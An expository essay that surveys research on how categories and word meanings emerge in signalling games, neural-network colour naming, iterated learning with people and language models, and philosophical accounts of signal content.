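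For comparison, Imel and colleagues scrambled the 2026 vocabularies by swapping words between numbers, which made them less efficient. They also simulated an older model of language evolution by Nowak and Krakauer, in which 20 individuals have offspring who learn from samples of their parents' behaviour. It did even worse than the scrambled vocabularies. But that model differs in several ways, including its all-or-nothing payoffs and lack of misperception, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

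Scrambling is also a weak test, because it can leave a word covering 20 and 60 but not the numbers in between, while similarity games tend to produce groups without such gaps. A tougher comparison would be a vocabulary that splits the numbers at random points into unbroken ranges. Results for colour suggest that such vocabularies might do well too.

### Neural networks that name colours

In *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (2022), Tucker, Levy and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to communicate about the 330 colour chips. The speaker saw a slightly blurred version of a chip and sent one of 330 signals, and the listener had to pick the chip out of a pair. Training rewarded success and accuracy and penalised complexity. Changing the weight of the penalty changed the number of signals the networks used, although all 330 remained available.

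The average distance from a human language to the nearest network's naming system was 0.16, where 0 means that the two systems are identical. For networks trained only to succeed at the task, it was 0.42. Success at the task was therefore not enough to produce human-like words, but the better networks were trained directly on the trade-off.

Carlsson and colleagues removed that aim. Their simulation passes a naming system down through generations, each consisting of one speaker and one listener. The first speaker learns from random names, and each later speaker learns from 300 examples of how the previous one named colours. The speaker and listener then play a similarity game, which changes the system a little, and the speaker names a new sample of colours for the next speaker to learn from. Carlsson and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each vocabulary size from three to ten words,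 and another 100 times with 100 words.

| What shapes the naming system | Result |
|---|---|
| Learning from the previous generation only | Often simpler than human languages, with one word for everything in about 6% of runs |
| Communication within one generation only | Often more complex than any language in the survey |
| Both | Within the human range of complexity |

With both processes at work, the vocabularies stayed in the human range even when the networks had 100 words available. The payoff did not penalise complexity. Carlsson and colleagues conclude that passing on a language creates a natural pressure towards simplicity, while communication favours detail.

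They also found that a vocabulary can easily come close to the bound. They built artificial vocabularies by choosing random chips as the centres of categories and giving each chip the name of a nearby centre, with some blurring. All of these vocabularies were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than human languages. Yet 38% were unlike any language in the survey, so efficiency alone cannot explain why people have the colour words they do.

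The generational process did better on this point. When Carlsson and colleagues started it from efficient but unfamiliar vocabularies, the average distance to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. Most three-word runs ended with a system like those of real three-word languages, while a smaller group ended near the theoretical optimum, which no language in the survey uses. A population may settle on a nearly optimal vocabulary that is easier to reach than the optimum.

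Communication can also make networks' colour words less like human ones. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first taught networks to name colours using about 12,400 human examples in English. The speaker then played a game in which a listener had to pick the right chip from three. The researchers varied the number of listeners and measured each category's convexity, which is the share of colours inside its outer boundary that belong to it, so a category with no gaps scores 1.

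| | Different words in use | Success | Average convexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from people | 13.6 | 87% | 0.60 |
| After playing with 1 listener | 31.8 | 94% | 0.24 |
| After playing with 5 listeners | 23.6 | 93% | 0.28 |
| After playing with 30 listeners | 21.7 | 92% | 0.31 |
| People | 49 | | 0.32 |

The game made the networks more successful and their categories more irregular. This does not contradict Jäger's result that stable groups in similarity games have no gaps, because this game gave no reward for near misses. A word that covers two separate patches of colour works as long as the wrong chips seldom fall into either patch. A fixed pair can get used to such a word, but a speaker who changes partners has less chance to develop private habits.

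Adding listeners also moved each word's average position further from that of its English counterpart, so more compact categories were not necessarily more like human ones. Giving the networks extra copies of examples with rare words reduced this drift. Zhang and colleagues got the best overall balance with 30 listeners and a moderate number of extra copies, which raised convexity to 0.37 and the vocabulary to about 30 words.

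Colour chips are unusually simple to name. *Bridging Semantics and Pragmatics in Information-Theoretic Emergent Communication* (Gualdoni and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach of Tucker and colleagues to naturalistic images. Human-like vocabularies emerged there too when training combined success in a particular context with general pressures on communication.

### People and language models with a few made-up words

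Experimenters can directly limit how many words people can use. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths did this in a 2013 experiment, which Imel and Zaslavsky describe and later imitate in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (2025). Volunteers saw a random selection of colour chips with made-up names, then named all 330 chips using only those words. Some of each person's answers were used to teach the next person, for thirteen generations. Xu and colleagues ran twenty such chains, four for each vocabulary size from two words to six, and started each chain with a random grouping of the chips.

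Over the generations, the groups became more regular and came to resemble those in the World Color Survey. The volunteers were not communicating with anyone, so they got no reward for helping a listener. They had to generalise from a few examples, and what they found hard to learn or remember tended to disappear.

Researchers disagree about what this process favours. Carstensen, Xu and colleagues reanalysed the chains in 2015 and found that the words had become more informative. They found the same for made-up words for spatial relations, such as one object being on or in another. Carr, Smith and colleagues replied in 2020 that learning makes vocabularies simpler and that informativeness must come from elsewhere. They based this on a mathematical model and further experiments on people. In the simulations by Carlsson and colleagues, learning alone produced vocabularies that were informative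 for their complexity but often too simple, which partly reconciles the two views.

Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the colour experiment with large language models. They first asked 39 models to name the 330 chips in English, and many did surprisingly badly given how much English text they had trained on. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came closest to English speakers.

They then gave four of the better models made-up words such as "tovo" and "feglu". The prompts described each colour as three numbers called "features", without mentioning colour. As in the human chains, a sample of the answers became the examples for the next generation. All four models turned random groupings into efficient ones within roughly four generations, but only Gemini covered the whole human range of complexity. The others drifted towards simpler systems. With 14 words, and so 84 examples to take into account,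 most of the models switched to simple systems immediately.

Imel and Zaslavsky shifted each final system around the range of hues to test whether its groupings fitted human colour space. This made Gemini's systems less efficient and less like human languages, which suggests that their boundaries were in meaningful places. The results for the other models were less clear. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.0 with stronger models, so these differences may not hold for current systems.

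Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a bias towards efficient categories and were not just repeating their training data. The made-up words rule out simple copying, but the models may still have recognised the three numbers as a colour code, since such codes are common online. When Imel and Zaslavsky replaced the colours with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, Gemini did poorly with numbers. With pictures instead, it again developed increasingly compact groups.

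### Different learners, similar groups

These results show that human-like groups of colours can form without a human mind or any wish to be efficient, though people and networks may arrive at them in different ways.

One reason for the resemblance is that the simulated agents start with a lot of information about human vision. Carlsson, Tucker, Zhang and their colleagues all describe colours by their position in a space called CIELAB, in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. An agent that groups nearby points in this space will therefore tend to group colours that people find similar. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many random vocabularies in the same space were unlike any human language. But 62% of the random vocabularies were closer to some human language than those were, without any learning.

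The volunteers already spoke a language with colour words, so someone who had learned "tovo" from a few greenish chips could extend it to everything they would normally call green. With only two words available, they might call both grass and the sky "tovo" while still having an ordinary word for each. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if all learners in a chain reason by Bayes's rule and share the same prior expectations, their languages eventually reflect those expectations, whatever the starting point. On this account, the chains show a shared bias but not its source, which could be the human eye, the volunteers' own language or a general preference for simple groups. Comparing chains of people whose languages divide colours differently would help to separate these explanations.

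*Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013) favours an explanation in which cultural transmission magnifies a perceptual bias. It relies on the category game of Puglisi and colleagues as a possible explanation of why languages have so few colour names. The agents in that game store categories, while Imel's senders store only a word for each number, yet both populations end up with a few broad groups.

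Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, note that many kinds of agents can learn a good mapping between signals and objects through many kinds of adaptation, so we can infer little from such a mapping about what produced it. They also object to treating meaning as only a mapping, because people use words to influence what others do, to talk about abstract things and to exploit ambiguity. A person who knows the word "blue" can ask for a bluer paint or complain that the sea is not blue today, but a match between two colour charts is not evidence that a network could do either.

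## Two senders, one receiver, and the question of who holds the category

Speakers who lack a word for a colour can combine the words they have, as in "reddish brown". In *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds*, Barrett (2007) simulated learners that could make up for a shortage of signals in a similar way. His game has four equally likely states, each with its own correct act, and two senders with two signals each. Both senders see the state, but neither sees what the other sends. The receiver sees both signals and knows who sent which. Neither sender can give every state its own signal, but together they can send four different pairs.

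### Three ways to split four states

Suppose the states are four outfits a professor might wear, as in Freeborn's example. A sender with two signals can divide them evenly in three ways.

| Split | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| By garment | Red dress, blue dress | Red suit, blue suit |
| By colour | Red dress, red suit | Blue dress, blue suit |
| Crosswise | Red dress, blue suit | Blue dress, red suit |

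Any two of these splits together identify the outfit. Two outfits that share a group in one split are always in different groups in the other two, so if the senders use different splits, each outfit gets a different pair of signals. An uneven split would not work, because if one sender used the same signal for three outfits, the other would have to tell all three apart with only two signals.

The senders can therefore make a perfect code from garment and colour, garment and crosswise, or colour and crosswise. Urn learners treat the outfits only as labels, so the three codes are equally likely to emerge, and two thirds of perfect codes include the crosswise split. Learners who reach the garment-and-colour code do so by luck, though someone who saw it would probably think they had noticed garments and colours.

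These codes can't be translated into each other signal by signal. A code based on colour and the crosswise split has no single signal for "dress". The nearest equivalent is "red and in the first crosswise group, or blue and in the second". If the codes differed only because one group of players used A where another used B, each signal in one code would have an exact translation in the other.

Barrett's learners found perfect codes most of the time. Each sender had an urn for each state, the receiver had an urn for each pair of signals, and all three players added a ball after a success. After a million plays, 73.1% of 2,000 runs had a success rate above 0.8, compared with 78.1% of runs with one sender and four signals. Playing a hundred times longer made no clear difference. The failed runs approached a success rate of about 3/4.

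With eight states and three senders, 33% of runs came close to a perfect code. This rose to 84% when the learners gained three balls after each success and lost one after each failure, above the 77% for one sender with eight signals. Eight states can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways, and 840 sets of three such splits identify every state.

### Do successful words pick out natural kinds?

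Barrett imagines that the Wookiees of *Star Wars* speak an eight-state language of this type. One sender's signals are "blue" and "green", another's are "hot" and "cold", and the third's are "odd" and "even". "Blue cold even" identifies state 2, which might lead a listener to take a large umbrella to a picnic. Because the language works perfectly, some Wookiees conclude that colour, temperature and parity are the basic qualities of matter. But a language that divided the states in completely different ways could have worked just as well.

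Barrett argues that a language's success alone is not evidence that its words stand for natural kinds, meaning groups that exist in the world whether or not anyone names them. In Barrett's game, a perfect language can develop even though the states have no natural groups. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, by contrast, thought that a word's record of successful predictions was some measure of how genuine a kind it stood for.

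A scientific theory can predict what will happen next even if other categories would work equally well. Barrett describes a game in which the receiver has to predict the next state. When two states always alternate, the players learn to predict perfectly, in the same way that they learn an ordinary signalling system. This example does not quite establish the point, since two states can be separated in only one way, but it extends easily. If the four outfits always came up in a fixed order, any of the three codes would support perfect prediction.

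The argument is weaker when signals sometimes get garbled and some mistakes are less serious than others. Suppose the outfit is a red dress and the receiver mishears one signal. With the garment-and-colour code, it guesses a blue dress or a red suit, each of which is half right. With the garment-and-crosswise code, if it mishears the garment signal, it guesses a blue suit, which is wrong in both respects. If half-right answers earned something, the garment-and-colour code would do better. Barrett's game has neither garbled signals nor partial rewards, so although it shows that success doesn't require natural kinds, it doesn't show that real languages ignore them.

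### Whether the receiver understands the parts

One sender in the garment-and-colour code has a signal for "dress" and the other has a signal for "red". The receiver may not understand either signal on its own. LaCroix proposed a test for this, which Freeborn simulated. After the players have learned the code, the second sender replaces "red" with an unfamiliar signal, such as "rouge". A receiver that understood "dress" would still know that "dress, rouge" meant one of the two dresses.

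The table gives the expected results just after the change. The success rates are for a receiver that guesses among the outfits it cannot rule out.

| Receiver | Information from "dress, blue" | Information from "dress, rouge" | Average information | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 bits | | 2 bits | 100% |
| Understands only whole pairs | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 62.5% |
| Understands each part | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 75% |

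In Freeborn's simulation, the standard receiver lost almost one bit of information. It has an urn for "dress, red" and another for "dress, blue", but none for "dress", so when it receives a new pair, it uses an urn with no record of success. It would behave the same way if the four pairs were four unrelated signals.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish between relations that merely exist and those that play a part in communication. Suppose monkeys call more loudly when a predator is closer, but listeners notice only whether there is a call. The relation between loudness and distance then plays no part in communication. Neither does the "dress" shared by "dress, red" and "dress, blue", as long as the receiver has a separate urn for each pair.

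Freeborn proposes two receivers that do understand the parts. The first has an urn for each single signal. When "dress, red" succeeds, it adds a ball for the red dress to both the "dress" urn and the "red" urn. If it chose acts in proportion to the balls in the two urns, it would be right only half the time, because the "dress" urn also holds balls for the blue dress and the "red" urn holds balls for the red suit. Freeborn therefore gives each act a weight of e^(x/T), where x is the act's share of the balls and T controls how strongly the receiver favours the leading act. With shares of 50%, 25% and 25% and a T of 0.05, the receiver chooses the red dress about 99% of the time.

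The second receiver keeps records for single signals and for pairs. It chooses by the pair, so it learns the code as often as the standard receiver does. When it receives "dress, rouge", it can still use what it knows about "dress" if it treats the unfamiliar signal as independent of everything it has learned. If it starts a new record for the pair instead, it loses almost a whole bit of information, even though it still has its record for "dress". A learner can therefore store a group without being able to use it when something changes.

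Human learners cope better than the standard receiver. Freeborn cites experiments in which people worked out the meanings of new messages from familiar parts.

### Separate urns for the sender, a shared urn for the receiver

In games with one sender, the receiver does combine the pooled states. In Barrett's failed run with three states, for example, the sender used signal B for both states 2 and 3 but had a separate urn for each state, while the receiver had a single urn for B, which held the rewards from both.

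We can see the difference by resetting one urn to one ball of each kind. Resetting the sender's urn for state 2 doesn't affect what the sender does in state 3, but resetting the receiver's urn for B lowers success in both states. The sender can also change its signal for state 2 without changing what it does in state 3, whereas the receiver cannot change its response to B in only one of the two states.

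The claim that urn learners have only separate habits is therefore true of the sender but not of the receiver. The receiver has something that depends on the whole group, though only because the two states reach it as the same signal. It has not detected any likeness between the states, and if the sender began using B for another state, the group would change without the receiver detecting it.

The receiver may also have learned very little about the group. With all-or-nothing payoffs, it only guesses between acts that each suit one state. In the alarm-call models, however, it can have a single act for the whole group.

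In the standard two-sender game, the first sender, who sends "dress", has a separate urn for each of the four outfits, and each of the receiver's urns serves only one outfit. No player therefore pools what it has learned about dresses. They are only an apparent category, although the record of the first sender's signals clearly shows them as a group.

### What the signal itself may mean

Fukunoue and Narikiyo hold that their agents did not know categories. This fits their sender, which has separate scores for the two states. It fits their receiver less well, because the receiver's scores for a shared signal reflect what happened in both states.

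Another possibility is that the group belongs to the meaning of the signal, whatever is going on inside the players. Skyrms defines a signal's informational content by how it changes the probability of each state. For each state, the change is

log₂[P(state given the signal) / P(state)].

Suppose there are three equally likely states and the sender sends signal A only in states 1 and 2. A raises the probability of each of these states from 1/3 to 1/2, a change of 0.58 bits, and reduces the probability of state 3 to zero. Its content is "state 1 or state 2". That content depends only on how common the states are and how the sender uses A, so it would be the same even if the receiver ignored A.

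Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, propose a second kind of content that depends on what the signal is good for. A signal can have functional content only if some process of selection keeps its use stable and the receiver does not respond to every signal in the same way. They first work out the baseline, which is the most that the players could earn on average if the receiver had no signals. The functional content consists of the states in which the response to the signal earns more than this. When the players have the same interests, the weight of each such state is

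P(state given the signal) × (payoff in that state − baseline),

and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

Informational and functional content can differ even when an observer sees a clear group. In the failed run, B's informational content was "state 2 or state 3", each equally likely. The receiver answered B with act 2 about 62% of the time and act 3 about 38%, against a baseline of 1/3. In the functional content, state 2 therefore has a weight of about 0.86 and state 3 about 0.14. If the receiver had chosen act 2 more than two thirds of the time, state 3 would have dropped out of the functional content, although the sender would still have used B for both states.

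Shea and colleagues also discuss the alarm-call example in which states 1 and 2 share signal A. The players earn 7 in state 1, 4 in state 2 and 10 in state 3. Without signals they could average 4.33, or 4 with the other version of the payoffs mentioned earlier. The payoff of 4 in state 2 is no higher than either figure, so the functional content of A is state 1 alone.

This result is questionable. If the sender used the other signal in state 2, the players would earn nothing there instead of 4. The sender therefore has a good reason to keep using A in state 2, even though the players earn less there than the baseline. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better ways to define functional content, and they consider a different baseline for some games with costly signals.

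Functional content can cover a whole group of states if a compromise act does well in all of them. Suppose one act earns 5 in states 1 and 2 and nothing in state 3, while each state also has a specialised act that earns 6 there and nothing elsewhere. If the receiver responds to A with the compromise act, it earns 5 in both states, well above the baseline of 3.33. On both accounts, A then means "state 1 or state 2".

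### Telling a group from a mistake

An observer who lists the states in which animals use a signal may include states in which they use it by mistake. Vervets occasionally give their leopard alarm for a cheetah. This could be an error, or the call could stand for large cats in general. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, argues that Skyrms's definition of content cannot allow for error. It excludes a state from a signal's content only if senders never use the signal in that state. So if a vervet ever gives the alarm for a cheetah, the definition includes cheetahs in the content and the call counts as true.

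Birch suggests that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where each state has its own signal. Suppose needy animals always beg for food, and healthy ones sometimes beg too. If only needy animals beg at the nearest separating equilibrium, then begging means "I am needy", and it is false when the animal is healthy.

This account has difficulty with games that have fewer signals than states, because they have no separating equilibrium. Birch considers a game with 100 states and 99 signals, in which 98 signals each indicate one state and the last indicates either state 99 or state 100. Adding a signal would make a separating equilibrium possible, but the 99th signal could then indicate either state 99 or state 100 alone. The account therefore gives the 99th signal no definite meaning in the original game, although it already seems to mean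 "state 99 or state 100".

The receiver's habits would sometimes determine how a new signal is used. In the alarm-call example, the receiver already responds to A with the best act for state 1, so a new signal would be more useful in state 2, and A would probably end up standing for state 1 alone. The three accounts can therefore be compared on the same signal.

| Account | What settles the content | Content of A in the alarm-call example |
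|---|---|---|
| Informational | How senders use A | State 1 or state 2 |
| Functional | Where the response to A beats the baseline | State 1 |
| Nearest separating equilibrium | What A would indicate if each state had its own signal | Probably state 1 |

Birch also considers counting states 99 and 100 as one state, which would restore a one-to-one code. But an observer could merge states this way for almost any signal they share. Vervets that give the same call for leopards and cheetahs make no mistake if the two count as one state, "large cat", but if they count as two, the call is either ambiguous or sometimes false. Birch calls this the partition problem and leaves it unsolved. One option is to merge states only if they have the same payoffs in all circumstances, but hardly any two situations in nature would meet that standard.

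Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that is not the actual one. Signal A does this in state 1 by raising the probability of state 2, and so would every signal that pools states. Shea and colleagues, discussing deception, reply that a sender who doesn't distinguish between two states is only leaving something out, just as a person who calls a wren a "bird" has not misled anyone about whether it is an ostrich.

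### Categorising with prototypes

The accounts so far concern what a signal means. In *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, Martínez asks instead what an agent must do to store or send information efficiently. In his main example, objects differ in two features, such as length and weight, and fall into four equally common clusters. An encoder turns each object into a signal, and a decoder uses the signal to estimate the object's features.

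If loss is measured by squared error, an efficient 2-bit code has four signals, one for each cluster. The decoder responds to each signal with the centre of its cluster, which serves as a prototype, or typical member. The encoder chooses the signal whose prototype is closest to the object. This reduces the average error by 94%, from about 30.6 to 1.93. Sending each of 4,000 objects exactly would take about 12 bits.

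Martínez counts this as categorising. He doesn't build categories into the model; the groups and prototypes follow from the clusters and the need to economise on information. Another example has nine features that birds tend to have, such as wings and feathers. Each feature matches a hidden variable (roughly, whether the object is a bird) 95% of the time. With one bit, the encoder need only report whether most of the features are present, and the decoder guesses that all of them are present or all absent. The decoder gets 5% of the features wrong, compared with 50% without a signal.

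The receiver in a similarity game works much like this decoder when it answers a signal with the average of the states that share it. On Martínez's view, the sender and receiver together would then be categorising, and neither would need a separate idea of the group.

However, different processes can produce the same efficient code. Martínez's encoder compares each object with prototypes. A sender with 4,000 separate habits could send the same signals for the same 4,000 objects without comparing anything. The two senders would behave differently only when given a new object.

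When O'Connor uses similarity games to model perception, the sender and receiver become parts of one organism, which changes the question of who holds the category. If an animal's visual system produces the same internal signal for two situations, the animal as a whole contains something that combines the results of its encounters with both. Birch suggests we might eventually explain mental representation in general as internal signalling. But a fixed link from a visual signal to an escape would be a very limited category, since the animal might be unable to use it for anything else.

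### Three tests

A record of past signals cannot show whether a learner represents a group, so observing what happens when something changes is more informative. Three tests are possible, and the results may differ for the sender and the receiver.

Suppose a sender has learned to use A in states 3 and 5 on a scale, then meets state 4 for the first time. A table learner, which has a separate habit for each state, has no habit yet for state 4, so it uses A half the time. A generalising learner, like the ones in O'Connor's simulations of vagueness, has already added some A balls to the urn for state 4. If A earned 20 balls in each of states 3 and 5, and 61% as many spread to each neighbouring state, the sender would use A in state 4 about 96% of the time.

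Passing this test does not show that the sender represents a group, because generalising requires only a sense of distance. O'Connor argues in *Evolving to Generalize* that generalising can evolve when similar states have similar payoffs. The generalising sender would also use A about 93% of the time in state 6, which lies outside the states it has learned. A harder test would use a new member of the group that looks different. For example, monkeys could learn that an unfamiliar animal attacks from the air, and researchers could then see whether they give their eagle alarm for it.

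Suppose states 1 and 2 share signal A, and the players learn in state 1 that a new act is now the right response. The receiver will also do the new act in state 2, because it receives A in both states. Even the simplest urn receiver passes this version of the test, but only because it cannot tell the states apart.

The result is different for the sender. A table learner that uses the same signal for states 1 and 2 can learn to open a box in state 1 without becoming more likely to open it in state 2. A generalising learner will become more likely to open it in state 2 if the states are close enough. To find out whether the group itself matters, an experimenter could compare state 2 with a state that is just as close to state 1 but has a different signal. A learner that uses the group would be more likely to open the box in state 2 than in the other state, while one that generalises only by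 distance would treat the two alike.

English speakers who learn "wren" and "ostrich" can still call both "birds". If the players in the previous example start using B for state 2, states 1 and 2 will no longer share a signal. But if the old group survives as a broader class, the players should still apply some of what they learn about one state to the other.

When states A and B no longer share a signal, the grouping doesn't persist in table learners. The sender always had a separate urn for each state, and the receiver now does too, so it loses the only link it had between them. A generalising learner will still carry some habits from one state to the other, but no more than to an equally close state that was never in the group.

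This test can give a false positive. If an experimenter blocks signal B, a table learner may go back to using A in state 2 just because the urn for that state still contains old A balls. An observer might wrongly conclude that the learner still thinks of states 1 and 2 as one class.

| Test | Table sender | Receiver with one urn per signal | Learner that generalises by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
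| New member | Guesses | Responds as usual to whatever signal it gets | Extends the signal to nearby states, inside the group or not |
| New task | Learns separately in each state | Carries the new act over to every state that shares the signal | Carries it over to nearby states, inside the group or not |
| New signal | Never linked the states | Loses the link | Still links nearby states, inside the old group or not |

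Freeborn's receiver with an urn for each single signal does better on the third test. If it begins with only "dress" and "suit", and a second sender later adds "red" and "blue", it can learn to identify each outfit while still using "dress" for what the two dresses have in common. When the colour signal is unfamiliar, the receiver can fall back on the broader group. It tends to lose that group if a new signal replaces the old one instead of being added to it.

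### Looking inside artificial agents

Some artificial agents have categories because their designers gave them a way to form categories. Zubek and colleagues describe a 2005 model by Steels and Belpaeme in which agents talk about colours. The sender sees four colours and sends a signal for one of them, and the receiver has to pick out that colour from the same four. The agents take turns in the two roles. They develop perceptual categories as well as words, and succeed only if both become coordinated across the population. No grouping of colours is correct in advance. In this model a category is separate from its word, so researchers can examine the category directly.

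Neural networks are harder to classify. They use the same connections for every input, so learning about one state usually changes how they respond to others. But unlike O'Connor's learners, they have no fixed measure of distance, because training also affects which inputs they treat as similar. Freeborn notes that the receiver with an urn for each single signal is equivalent to a very simple neural network with four inputs for the signals and four outputs for the acts.

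Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied the internal activity of pairs of networks that had learned to communicate about photographs. They compared how similar the images were to one another in the sender's activity, in the receiver's and in the original input. The sender and receiver represented the images in almost the same way, but their representations did not capture what kinds of object the images showed. The networks could even communicate about random visual noise. Two agents can therefore communicate successfully and have closely matching representations without sharing categories such as "dog" or "boat".

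Researchers can design games that are harder for networks to win by matching incidental details. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of languages developed by artificial agents, includes a game by Mu and Goodman in which the players communicate about a set of pictures. The set might show red triangles of different sizes in different places, so a signal for only the size or position of one triangle is of little use. The game therefore includes something like the new-member test.

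Success still wouldn't show whether a network could use the group for anything else. To test that, researchers could train a small additional network on a new task, giving it the sender's internal activity for only some members of the group. If it then worked for the other members, but less well for equally similar pictures outside the group, the sender's internal activity would contain the group in a form usable for another task.
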